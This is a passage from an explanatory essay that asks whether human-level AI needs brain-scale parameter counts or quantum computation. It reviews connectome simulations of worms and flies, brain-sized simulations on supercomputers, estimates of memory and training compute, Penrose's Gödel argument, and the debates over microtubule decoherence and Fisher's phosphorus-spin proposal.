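Gwern proposes a way it could help, though he rates the idea as unlikely. In his account, the brain is an extremely large network that changes its connections in big steps and learns from a small, varied set of experiences. The big steps push the network past solutions that merely fit the examples until it finds one that generalises. Such a learner would perform badly for a long time and remember few details, but it would eventually understand more robustly than today's models. This would fit children's slow development and patchy memory.

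People may need fewer examples than neural networks because of what they have already learned, rather than because they have more connections. At the MIT discussion, Hinton argued that researchers used to compare undergraduates, who had about 20 years of learning behind them, with networks that had learned nothing. He argued that trained language models come much closer to undergraduates in how many examples they need for a new task. Gwern also lists narrow comparisons in which networks learn about as well as animals or people from similar data, including one between a transformer and chicks raised in virtual reality.

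Prior learning explains why an adult picks up a new card game quickly, but not how a child gets that far on 10^8 words, unless evolution supplied much of the learning in advance. Evidence from patients doesn't settle whether a model needs as many connections as the brain. Some people who lost a hemisphere in childhood finished high school, so half the usual connections can be enough for ordinary learning, but the brain has 50 to 150 times as many connections as the models.

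Gwern suggests testing the idea by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, using high learning rates that rise and fall in cycles, and then checking them on arithmetic, small images and inputs designed to fool them. A more complete test would be to train networks of 10^10 to 10^14 parameters on the same 10^9 words, once with the usual method and once with Gwern's.

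The computation is feasible even at the top of that range. Training a model with 10^14 parameters on one pass over 10^9 tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as DeepMind used to train Gopher. Memory is the harder requirement to meet. Common training methods keep about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 1,600 terabytes in all. Holding that much would take more than 8,000 chips with 190 gigabytes each, which a large AI company has.

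Hoffmann's scaling law predicts that the largest network would do poorly with so little text. If it learned far more than the law predicts, and larger networks kept doing better, that would be strong evidence that extra connections make up for scarce experience. If it did poorly, that would rule out only the training methods tried, since the brain may use its connections in a way nobody has thought of yet.

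### What counts as human-level

Gwern raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks the brain needs all its synapses. If GPT-3 was a thousandth of the size of a brain, and the brain uses its connections as well as GPT-3 does, then people must have abilities that would take another 999 networks of that size. Anyone who holds this view has to say what those abilities are. The difficulty is smaller for Kimi K3 but remains, because the neocortex has room for about 53 more networks of Kimi K3's size.

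The brain may use its extra connections inefficiently, or for learning. It may also use them for abilities that on-screen tests don't measure, such as walking across a crowded room or feeling for a dropped key. How much this second explanation matters depends on whether "human-level" includes those abilities.

If human-level AI means knowing as much as an educated adult, models passed that level with about 1 percent of the brain's connections. The best closed models have also matched or exceeded most experts at solving hard problems that someone else has stated precisely, at least in mathematics. This ability probably doesn't require 10^14 parameters, since that would be a sudden break from the record of open models.

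Inventing a problem is a stricter standard than solving one. At the MIT discussion, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, distinguished three levels of creativity: blending what a system has seen, extending it to something new, and inventing something of a different kind, such as the game of Go. In 2023 he thought AI had reached the first two levels but not the third. The FrontierMath results can't show whether that has changed, because people wrote the problems.

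Doing a whole job is an even stricter test. Employees keep learning for years, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns during a task has to fit in its notes and the text it is processing. Gwern lists this lack of continual learning as one of the model's handicaps, along with its limited ability to keep thinking about a problem. Neither is obviously due to size. A network with 10^14 parameters would also lack continual learning if its developers fixed its parameters after training.

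The counting argument is strongest if "human-level" means learning as people do, from about 10^8 words and a childhood of looking and touching. No language model of any size has done that. A trillion parameters may be too few, or the training method may be wrong. We can't tell which from the models now in use, because they all learned from far more text.

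## Brain wiring and brain-scale networks simulated on ordinary computers

Today's AI models differ from the brain in both wiring and size, so comparing them with people can't separate the effects of each. Simulations let researchers study wiring and size separately. Researchers can copy the wiring of a small nervous system into a computer and check whether the copy behaves like the animal. They can also build a network with as many connections as a human brain and test whether an ordinary computer can run it.

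### A worm with 302 neurons

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists completed the first one in 1986, for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses, few enough for a laptop to simulate easily, but forty years later nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does.

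The map leaves out most of what the connections do. Electron microscope images show which neurons touch and how many synapses join them, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or how the receiving neuron responds. To build a model from the worm's wiring in *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) had to assume that two synapses are twice as strong as one, and that the transmitter a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets. A reviewer of their paper noted that the wiring data are purely structural and described earlier models of the worm as "largely unsatisfying".

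The worm is good evidence that a wiring map is not a working model, but it is not evidence about how large a network ordinary computers can run. In a mailing-list post, a contributor named John argues that if researchers have struggled for decades to simulate the worm's roughly 300 neurons, they have little hope of simulating the billions in a human brain. But the worm simulations lack measurements that a faster computer would not supply.

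### Predictions from the fly's wiring

The fruit fly is a harder and more informative case. The connectome of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Two studies that year tested how much a model can predict from a fly's wiring.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They combined several partial maps into one network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. They used the maps to set which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and studies of transmitters and receptors to set which connections excite and which inhibit.

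The strength of a single synapse and the way each neuron responds were still unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of the same type are alike, which left only 734 numbers to find: a resting voltage and a response speed for each of the 64 cell types, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types. They found them by gradient descent, training the network to estimate how fast and in which direction each part of a video was moving, without using any recordings of neural activity.

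The team then compared the model's neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that detected motion best. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and the median prediction of those ten versions was right for all 32 cell types whose response was known. The model also correctly predicted which two families of neurons first detect the direction of motion, and that nine types feeding into them do not detect direction.

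A count of synapses can greatly overstate how many independent numbers describe a network. The fly model has about 2,000 connections for every number set during training, because the fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit at each point of its field of view. The human neocortex is probably much less repetitive, though, and it stores far more learned information.

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the whole fly brain in less detail. Each model neuron adds up the spikes it receives while the total slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total reaches a threshold. They built the model from the brain's wiring and the transmitter each neuron uses, instead of training it to perform a task. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding.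 They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger the feeding motor neurons, then tested the predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies. Touch-sensing neurons in the model likewise activated a small circuit that makes flies clean their antennae.

These results are impressive for models that leave out so much. But feeding, grooming and motion detection are among the fly's best-understood behaviours, and they depend on fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles or to a few specialised cells. The studies don't show that wiring alone could predict what a fly learns or how it chooses between food and a mate.

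### Comparing real wiring with altered wiring

Researchers can test whether particular wiring matters by scrambling it and seeing what changes. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes such a test on an earlier, partial map of the fly's brain with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. The researchers compared the original network with a version in which they had shuffled each neuron's connections. When they let synapses in both networks weaken briefly after use, as many real synapses do, activity in the original became stable, but the shuffled version developed seizure-like firing.

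So two networks with the same number of connections can behave very differently. But the test covered only activity at rest, and the researchers estimated many of the connections from the shapes of neurons instead of seeing the synapses. The test shows that the real wiring helps keep activity stable, but not that it makes the fly more capable.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that their model needed both detailed wiring and training to make accurate predictions. When they kept the full wiring but set the 734 unknown values at random, the model still predicted well which neurons prefer brightening or dimming light, but it predicted motion detection poorly. When they trained a model using only which cell types connect, without the detailed connections between individual cells, it predicted neural activity poorly.

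This is strong evidence that wiring matters for how a fly detects motion, but it isn't evidence that a machine needs the same wiring to do so. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that many different artificial networks can learn the same task. The distinction matters for AI because developers want the brain's abilities and usually don't care whether each artificial unit behaves like a particular neuron.

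The strength of connections matters too. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* simulates a square millimetre from each of 34 areas in one hemisphere, with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. When synapses between areas were as strong as those within them, the areas had little influence on one another. The model's activity matched human recordings and brain scans best after the researchers strengthened the synapses between areas without changing the wiring.

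Researchers can also draw different conclusions from the same wiring map. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) notes that short paths connect almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which suggests that signals could spread widely. But its analysis predicts that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. To settle the question, researchers will need to stimulate neurons in living flies and measure which others respond. More generally, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) note in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that the available wiring data always fit more than one model.

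### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors" and said that the emulated brain's own circuits drove these behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

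Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. In it, the team describes joining the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body. The brain model controls the body's turning, forward speed, grooming and feeding through only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn the walking commands into leg movements.

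Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. They also added Lappalainen's model of vision, but they call its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The brain model can't learn, and it largely leaves out hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon says the result does not prove that structure alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour. The simulated brain influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but machine learning supplies much of the most lifelike movement.

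Brunton and colleagues built their digital sphinx to show how misleading such movement can be. According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, they posted it in response to Eon's announcement, two weeks later. They connected the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated six-legged fly. Signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs, and the fly walked realistically.

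The worm's wiring isn't designed for walking on six legs. The artificial network did all the learning, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. A reviewer pointed out that they didn't run that comparison. Other reviewers noted that a worm's wriggling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm. Even so, the sphinx shows that realistic behaviour is not enough to establish that a simulated brain works like the real one.

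The same problem returned on a larger scale in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and programmers soon connected it to video games such as *Doom*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines several of these demonstrations, including one that plays *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its creator had trained it too heavily on a single song, and it could not play others and made little use of its visual input. Mineault concludes that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't link sensation to movement in a complete loop.

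### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

Nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain, so researchers who simulate networks of that size use brain scans and statistics to decide which neurons to connect. Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022; journal version 2024). They used MRI scans of one of the researchers to set how many neurons each small block of the brain contained and how likely neurons in different blocks were to connect. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

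The simulation had as many neurons as the human brain but far fewer synapses. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, although they note that a human neuron can have as many as 10,000. Multiplying these averages by the numbers of neurons gives about 23.9 trillion connections. The published total is twice that, possibly because each connection acts through two kinds of receptor and the total counts both.

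To make the model resemble the researcher's brain, the team adjusted its synapse strengths until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed those in his scans. The two sets of signals correlated at 0.93 while he rested. Because the model was adjusted to match the scanned signals, this correlation doesn't show that it could have predicted them.

A second test came closer to a mental task. The researcher rated how pleasant he found each of 30 pictures. The team used scans of his visual cortex to estimate the signals it was receiving, fed those signals into the simulation and predicted his ratings from the activity that followed. The predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.575, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variance. But the simulation received signals that his brain had already produced, not the pictures themselves, so some of the information about his ratings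 may already have been in its input.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses in *CerebroSim*. They used 18,432 of the 22,680 computers, or nodes, in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The number of synapses is on the scale of a real brain, but only about two thirds of the usual estimate for the neocortex alone. The table compares these runs with two smaller ones that have more synapses per neuron. Feng and colleagues cite the mouse simulation, which ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

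| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-scale spiking network model* | 3.47 million | 42.8 billion | 12,300 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 |

The mouse simulation used 145,728 nodes, eight times as many as CerebroSim, although it had nearly 4,000 times fewer synapses. The machines differ, but the mouse simulation needed much of its computing power because it modelled each neuron's electrical behaviour in more detail. Whether a classical computer can simulate a brain therefore depends heavily on how much of that detail thinking requires.

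Communication between nodes is a further limit. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, only about 1 percent of the peak speed of the nodes it used. Spikes travel in tiny messages to scattered destinations, so the processors spend much of their time moving data. This supports Dettmers's objection to measuring computers by arithmetic speed alone. A classical machine would probably run an artificial network of the same size more efficiently, because such networks mostly multiply large, regular tables of numbers.

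### Brain-sized networks without human abilities

CerebroSim didn't think, talk or solve problems. Feng and colleagues showed patterns of spikes from 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch, under normal conditions and in simulated epilepsy. The synapses had fixed, random strengths because the researchers judged that too little is known about synaptic learning to model it across a whole brain.

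One of their methods saves memory by not storing synapses at all. Each time a neuron fires, the program can restart a random-number generator from the same seed to recreate the neuron's targets and the strengths and delays of its synapses. In a simulation of a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of what it had been. The method works only because the synapses are random and fixed, so they hold nothing learned from experience. If experience had changed them, the program would have to store the changes.

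In 2022, a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system for training artificial neural networks called mixture-of-experts models on a Sunway supercomputer. They measured its speed on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and reported that it could train models with up to 174 trillion, slightly more than Tang's count of synapses in the neocortex. The team was testing the hardware and software, and did not produce a finished model with human-level abilities.

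These cases show that 10^14 connections are not enough by themselves, but they leave open whether that many would be enough with a reasonable design and good training. CerebroSim was not trained, so its lack of ability is as expected as Kimi K3's would have been before training, when its parameters were still random. Testing whether training would make the difference requires a brain-sized network that has learned, which nobody has built.

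Copying a human connectome would be one way to obtain such a network without training it, since a brain's wiring already reflects what the person has learned. But the copy would also need the strengths of the synapses and the responses of the cells, which researchers still can't measure throughout even a worm's nervous system.

### Image data and the memory a brain needs

The claim that no computer could hold a human brain often comes from misunderstanding the 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) that Shapson-Coe and colleagues recorded for one cubic millimetre of cortex. If every cubic millimetre needed that much memory, a man's neocortex of 514,000 cubic millimetres would need about 7 × 10^20 bytes, far more than any computer has.

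But the 1.4 petabytes are photographs, which have to be sharp enough to show where one cell ends and the next begins, and most of each picture shows something other than a synapse. The sample has about 153 million synapses, so the images take up about 9 million bytes per synapse. Storing one byte per synapse instead would take about 153 megabytes.

In his mailing-list post, John makes the error worse. He multiplies the 1.4 petabytes by a million to cover the whole brain, then by the 57,000 cells in the sample, then by its 150 million synapses, and finally by an unknown amount of information per neuron. Even without the last step, the result is about 10^34 bytes. The images already include all the cells and synapses, so multiplying by their numbers makes no sense. He concedes that a simulation might need only a billionth of this, but that would still be about 10^25 bytes, nearly a hundred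 billion times the memory needed to store one byte per synapse.

A list of connections must record which neurons each synapse joins as well as its strength. Nowinski calculated that this takes 9 bytes per connection. At that size, the wiring of the whole neocortex would take about 1.4 petabytes, roughly as much as the photographs of one cubic millimetre. An artificial network with regular layers needs much less storage per connection, because a parameter's position in its table shows which units it connects.

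A faithful simulation might need several numbers per synapse to capture its timing and chemistry. At 100 bytes per synapse, the neocortex would take 15 petabytes, slightly more than the 13 petabytes of memory in LineShine. That is a lot for one machine, but within reach of classical computers.

### Storing and running 10^14 parameters

A network with one parameter for each synapse in the neocortex takes 150 terabytes at one byte each. A current Nvidia server rack for AI has 72 chips with 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 20.7 terabytes in all:

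150 / 20.7 ≈ 7.2

Eight racks could therefore hold the network, with a little memory left for the text it is processing. The chips in Lu's simulation had only 16 gigabytes each, but together they also had enough memory to hold it.

The network would also run at a useful speed. Wright and colleagues argue that a model with 10^18 parameters would be impractical on computers that keep memory separate from processing, because moving the parameters takes too long. A model with 1.5 × 10^14 parameters is almost 7,000 times smaller, and the 576 chips in eight racks can read them in parallel. Each chip would hold about 260 gigabytes and, at 8 terabytes per second, could read it all in about 0.03 seconds. The network could therefore produce up to 30 tokens a second, even if it used every parameter for each one. Communication between racks would slow it down, but it could still keep up with speech.

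Classical computers have already simulated 100 trillion simple synapses, and a few racks can store that many parameters. So one version of the quantum claim, that classical computers can't simulate a network the size of the brain, is wrong if size means the number of connections.

### The cost of training

Training a network is much harder than storing it. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, training a network with 10^14 parameters that uses all of them for every token takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP.

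Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The brain-scale network would need 2,400 times as much. A million chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP/s, working at 40 percent of full speed, would take 95 years to train it. Chips five times as fast would take 19 years.

No company can do this now, but nothing about classical computing rules it out. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 2,400-fold increase would take about five years. Growth may well slow before then, because chips, electricity and money are limited.

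The cost also depends on the developer's choices. The next table shows the cost if the developer uses less text, or builds a mixture-of-experts model that uses the same share of its parameters per token as Kimi K3, about 1 in 27. The smaller amount of text is 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the same amount used earlier to estimate the benefit of a hundred times more parameters.

| Model with 10^14 parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Compared with Grok 4 |
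|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every parameter per token | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP | 2,400 times |
| Uses 1 in 27 | 2 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 89 times |
| Uses every parameter per token | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 18 times |
| Uses 1 in 27 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.7 times |

According to the last row of the table, a developer could train a brain-scale model with less computation than Grok 4 took. The developer could also supply enough memory, since 78 of the racks described above would hold the 1,600 terabytes that training needs. In practice, the run would take longer than these figures imply, because the chips would have to exchange data between a very large number of experts.

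Developers have had good reasons not to train a model this large. The scaling law predicts that so many parameters would bring only a small improvement without more text, and the finished model would be expensive to serve. They could put the same computation into better data or into training a smaller model to reason. The shortage of text is also harder to fix than the shortage of chips, and a quantum computer would not supply more text.

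## Whether the brain computes with quantum states

Classical computers can store and run a network with as many connections as the brain, so the brain's size is no reason to think AI needs a quantum computer. The two remaining arguments for needing one are that the brain is itself a quantum computer and that classical computers can't simulate its chemistry.

Brains and laptops both depend on quantum mechanics, which explains how atoms bond, how molecules react and how electrons flow through transistors. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) points out that engineers design transistors so that individual quantum events don't change the result. A quantum computer instead uses superposition and entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurement results agree in ways no classical link can reproduce.

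Finding a quantum effect in brain tissue therefore does not show that the brain performs quantum computation, and even if it does, that computation might contribute nothing to thought. Much of the research is also about consciousness, or having experiences, while the question for AI is about ability. A machine might be able to do everything a person can without experiencing anything.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

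The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has the best-known argument that no ordinary computer can match the human mind. It starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to apply. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then G(F) is true but F can't prove it.

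The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see the truth of such sentences and so are not machines. Penrose's later version, in the summary from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, has four steps:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
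3. I therefore know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′). But F′ should contain everything I can work out on the assumption that I am F, so the assumption is false.

The same steps work for any F, so Penrose concludes that no computer program captures human mathematical understanding.

The standard objection is to step 2. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To go beyond F and conclude that G(F) is true, a person must know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about the whole of their own reasoning. Even careful mathematicians have believed contradictory things. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

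Penrose replies that such errors are slips that mathematicians can correct, and that his concern is what they can establish beyond doubt. This makes the argument about an ideal mathematician instead of a real one. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, takes Penrose's second argument, set out above, more seriously than most critics do. But he argues that the belief that we know ourselves to be sound leads to the contradiction, whether or not we are machines. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, also concentrates on what a reasoner can consistently believe about itself.

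The argument still has defenders. *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument"* extends it from minds to the physical world and argues that later work has answered the objection from inconsistency. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse", which is closer to what most logicians think.

Even if Penrose were right, his argument would not support building quantum computers for AI. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly, so a quantum computer can't solve a problem that no classical program can solve. Penrose accepts this and looks to a new theory of physics instead. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* treats his Gödel argument and his ideas about the quantum brain as completely separate issues, and someone could accept either without the other.

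The limit he describes also has little to do with ordinary ability. No job requires a person to recognise the Gödel sentence of their own mind, and models on classical computers have solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 despite the limit.

### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose developed his physical proposal, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They place the process in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. The walls of microtubules consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between shapes.

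In Orch OR, many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two shapes together and carry out a quantum computation, while a gel of another protein, actin, shields them from the rest of the cell. The two shapes put the protein's mass in slightly different places. Mass curves space and time, so the superposition also combines two slightly different curvatures. Penrose thinks that such a state is unstable and collapses by itself after roughly

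τ ≈ ħ/E

where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements and ħ is a constant of quantum physics. A larger mass collapses sooner. In standard quantum theory the outcome of a measurement is random, but Penrose supposes that these collapses follow a rule that no computer could calculate. In his and Hameroff's account, they produce moments of consciousness and influence how neurons fire.

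*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, 2002) gives an example in which a superposition of a billion tubulin molecules would last about half a second. If a tenth of each cell's tubulin took part, the superposition would involve about 1,000 neurons.

Litt and colleagues object that microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and ask whether carrots and rutabagas compute with quantum states too. Neuroscientists can point to differences in cells and circuits to explain why people outperform other animals at some tasks, but Orch OR offers no comparable explanation. Hameroff replied in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* that his theory is compatible with ordinary computation by neurons. He doubts that such computation alone can explain gamma synchrony, a fast electrical rhythm across the brain that some researchers link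 to consciousness. Even if he is right, it wouldn't follow that there is a mental task ordinary neurons can't do.

### The decoherence dispute

A quantum computation has to finish before contact with the surroundings destroys its superpositions. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long superpositions would last in the brain.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) pass through its membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions both inside and outside the cell. A single collision with another ion or a water molecule reveals which side an ion is on, and that is enough to destroy the superposition of all of them. The lifetime is therefore about

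τ ≈ 1/(N·n·σ·v)

where N is the number of ions in superposition, n the density of the particles they collide with, σ the target area for a collision and v the typical speed. This comes to about 10^-20 seconds. Even a tiny neuron that fired by letting in one ion would lose its superposition in about 10^-14 seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, which is a change in the direction of electrical polarisation that travels along the tube and carries a charge of about 940 electrons. If the kink were in two places at once, the nearest ion outside the tube would destroy this superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is ten billion times as long, and speech and thought take longer still.

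Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely, and say that Orch OR doesn't need them. But they argue that Tegmark's microtubule calculation tests the wrong model, because Orch OR involves proteins in two shapes, not a kink in two places. They made three main corrections:

- They reduced the distance between the two superposed positions from 24 nanometres to about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times smaller.
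- They treated tubulin as an electric dipole, with positive and negative ends whose effects partly cancel, instead of as a net charge.
- They allowed for the way water weakens electric forces.

With these changes, the lifetime rises to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. They add that the actin gel could raise it to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds, long enough to affect a neuron.

| Superposition | Estimated lifetime | Source |
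|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 s | Tegmark |
| Kink at two places on a microtubule | 10^-13 s | Tegmark |
| Tubulin in two slightly different shapes | 10^-5 to 10^-4 s | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same, with microtubules in actin gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 s | Hagan and colleagues |

Nearly all of the increase in lifetime before the gel is included comes from the first correction, which assumes that the two shapes differ by no more than the width of a nucleus. It is hard to see how so small a difference could affect anything else in the cell. Hagan and colleagues themselves suppose that a change of shape moves tubulin's mass by about 0.2 nanometres, a tenth of the radius of one of its halves. In their formula, the lifetime is inversely proportional to this distance, so at 0.2 nanometres it falls to less than a billionth of a second without the gel, and is less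 than a millionth even with it.

They also object that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter-lived superpositions as the temperature approaches absolute zero, while experiments show the opposite. The objection is fair, but their corrected formula has the same flaw, which casts doubt on their own longer estimates of these lifetimes. Their strongest reply may be that a supply of energy could maintain a quantum state against disturbance, as it does in a laser at room temperature, but nobody has shown that this happens in microtubules.

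Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, find Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but they don't think that Tegmark's calculations for particular processes rule out every quantum model of the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp proposed one such model in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), in which thoughts influence the brain even though decoherence is rapid. He says his model doesn't rely on the effects used in quantum computation, so it gives no reason to think AI needs a quantum computer.

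Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, found little reason to think that the brain performs quantum computation. A quantum computer has to keep its qubits isolated from their surroundings while controlling how they interact, but brain tissue is warm and wet, and its molecules constantly disturb one another. They also stressed that known quantum algorithms have a large advantage for only a few kinds of problem, and that ordinary neural processing already explains many things that once seemed mysterious.

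Error correction is another obstacle. A classical computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking the majority value. An unknown qubit state can't be copied, and measuring a qubit to check it can destroy its superposition. Engineers instead correct errors using groups of entangled qubits and carefully chosen joint measurements, a scheme that Litt and colleagues think is unlikely to have evolved. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the spiral arrangement of tubulin around a microtubule could correct errors, but they don't describe a working mechanism.

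### Fisher's nuclear spins

In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) accepts that most quantum states in the brain vanish almost at once, and looks for an exception. Atomic nuclei can have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets, and they interact only weakly with their surroundings. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that nuclei with a spin of one half hold a quantum state longest, because electric fields don't disturb them. Apart from hydrogen, phosphorus is the only common element in living things that has such a nucleus, so Fisher proposes it as the brain's qubit.

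A free phosphate ion keeps its spin state for about a second. Fisher thinks that a cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates, called a Posner molecule, could keep it much longer. Magnetic fields from nearby water would normally scramble the spins within a thousandth of a second. But the molecule tumbles about 10^11 times a second, so these fields largely average out. The estimated lifetime is

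10^11 / (10^3)² = 10^5 seconds

or about a day. Here 10^3 is the rate, per second, at which the fields would turn the spins if the molecule stood still.

Fisher then describes how the spins could affect a neuron:

1. An enzyme splits a pyrophosphate ion into two phosphates with entangled spins.
2. Each phosphate joins a different Posner molecule, which entangles the two molecules.
3. Neurons take in Posner molecules when they recover the small packets that have just released transmitter.
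4. Inside a neuron, the spins of two Posner molecules affect whether they bind together. A bound pair then breaks up and releases 18 calcium ions, which cause the neuron to release more transmitter.
5. Because the molecules are entangled with others elsewhere, binding in one neuron changes the chance of binding in another, so the two neurons' firing becomes linked.

*Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares the fourth step with the Kane quantum computer, a design that also stores qubits in the spins of phosphorus nuclei. The Kane design reads each spin through a nearby electron, while Fisher's proposal reads it through chemical binding.

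Tegmark's figures don't refute this proposal, because they are for the positions of charged particles, not for spins. He also argues more generally that any quantum system in the brain decoheres as soon as it communicates with neurons. This is a good reason to doubt that a conscious thought could itself be a superposition. But it doesn't exclude a quantum computation with a classical result, since every quantum computation ends with a measurement.

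The chemistry looks more doubtful. In 2023, Shivang Agarwal and colleagues published simulations in which Posner molecules lacked the symmetry that Fisher's mechanism needs, and entanglement between two of them lasted less than a second. In the simulations, smaller clusters, with four phosphates instead of six, stayed entangled for hundreds of seconds. Those clusters might serve as the memory instead, but Fisher's account of how spins control binding would have to be reworked for them.

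Fisher suggested testing his idea with lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder that may replace some of the calcium in a Posner molecule. Lithium has two stable isotopes, versions of the atom with different nuclei, and they should disturb the phosphorus spins differently. He cites a 1986 report that mother rats became unusually alert on one isotope and unusually sluggish on the other, and calls for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

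In 2025, Joshua Straub, Fisher and colleagues reported a related effect in test tubes. Under some conditions, solutions with lithium-7 formed more calcium phosphate particles than otherwise identical solutions with lithium-6. They call this evidence for a possible quantum effect. The result is encouraging for Fisher, but the experiment included no neurons and did not measure entanglement. Lithium-7 is also about 17 percent heavier than lithium-6, and a difference in mass can change the speed of a reaction even if spin has no effect.

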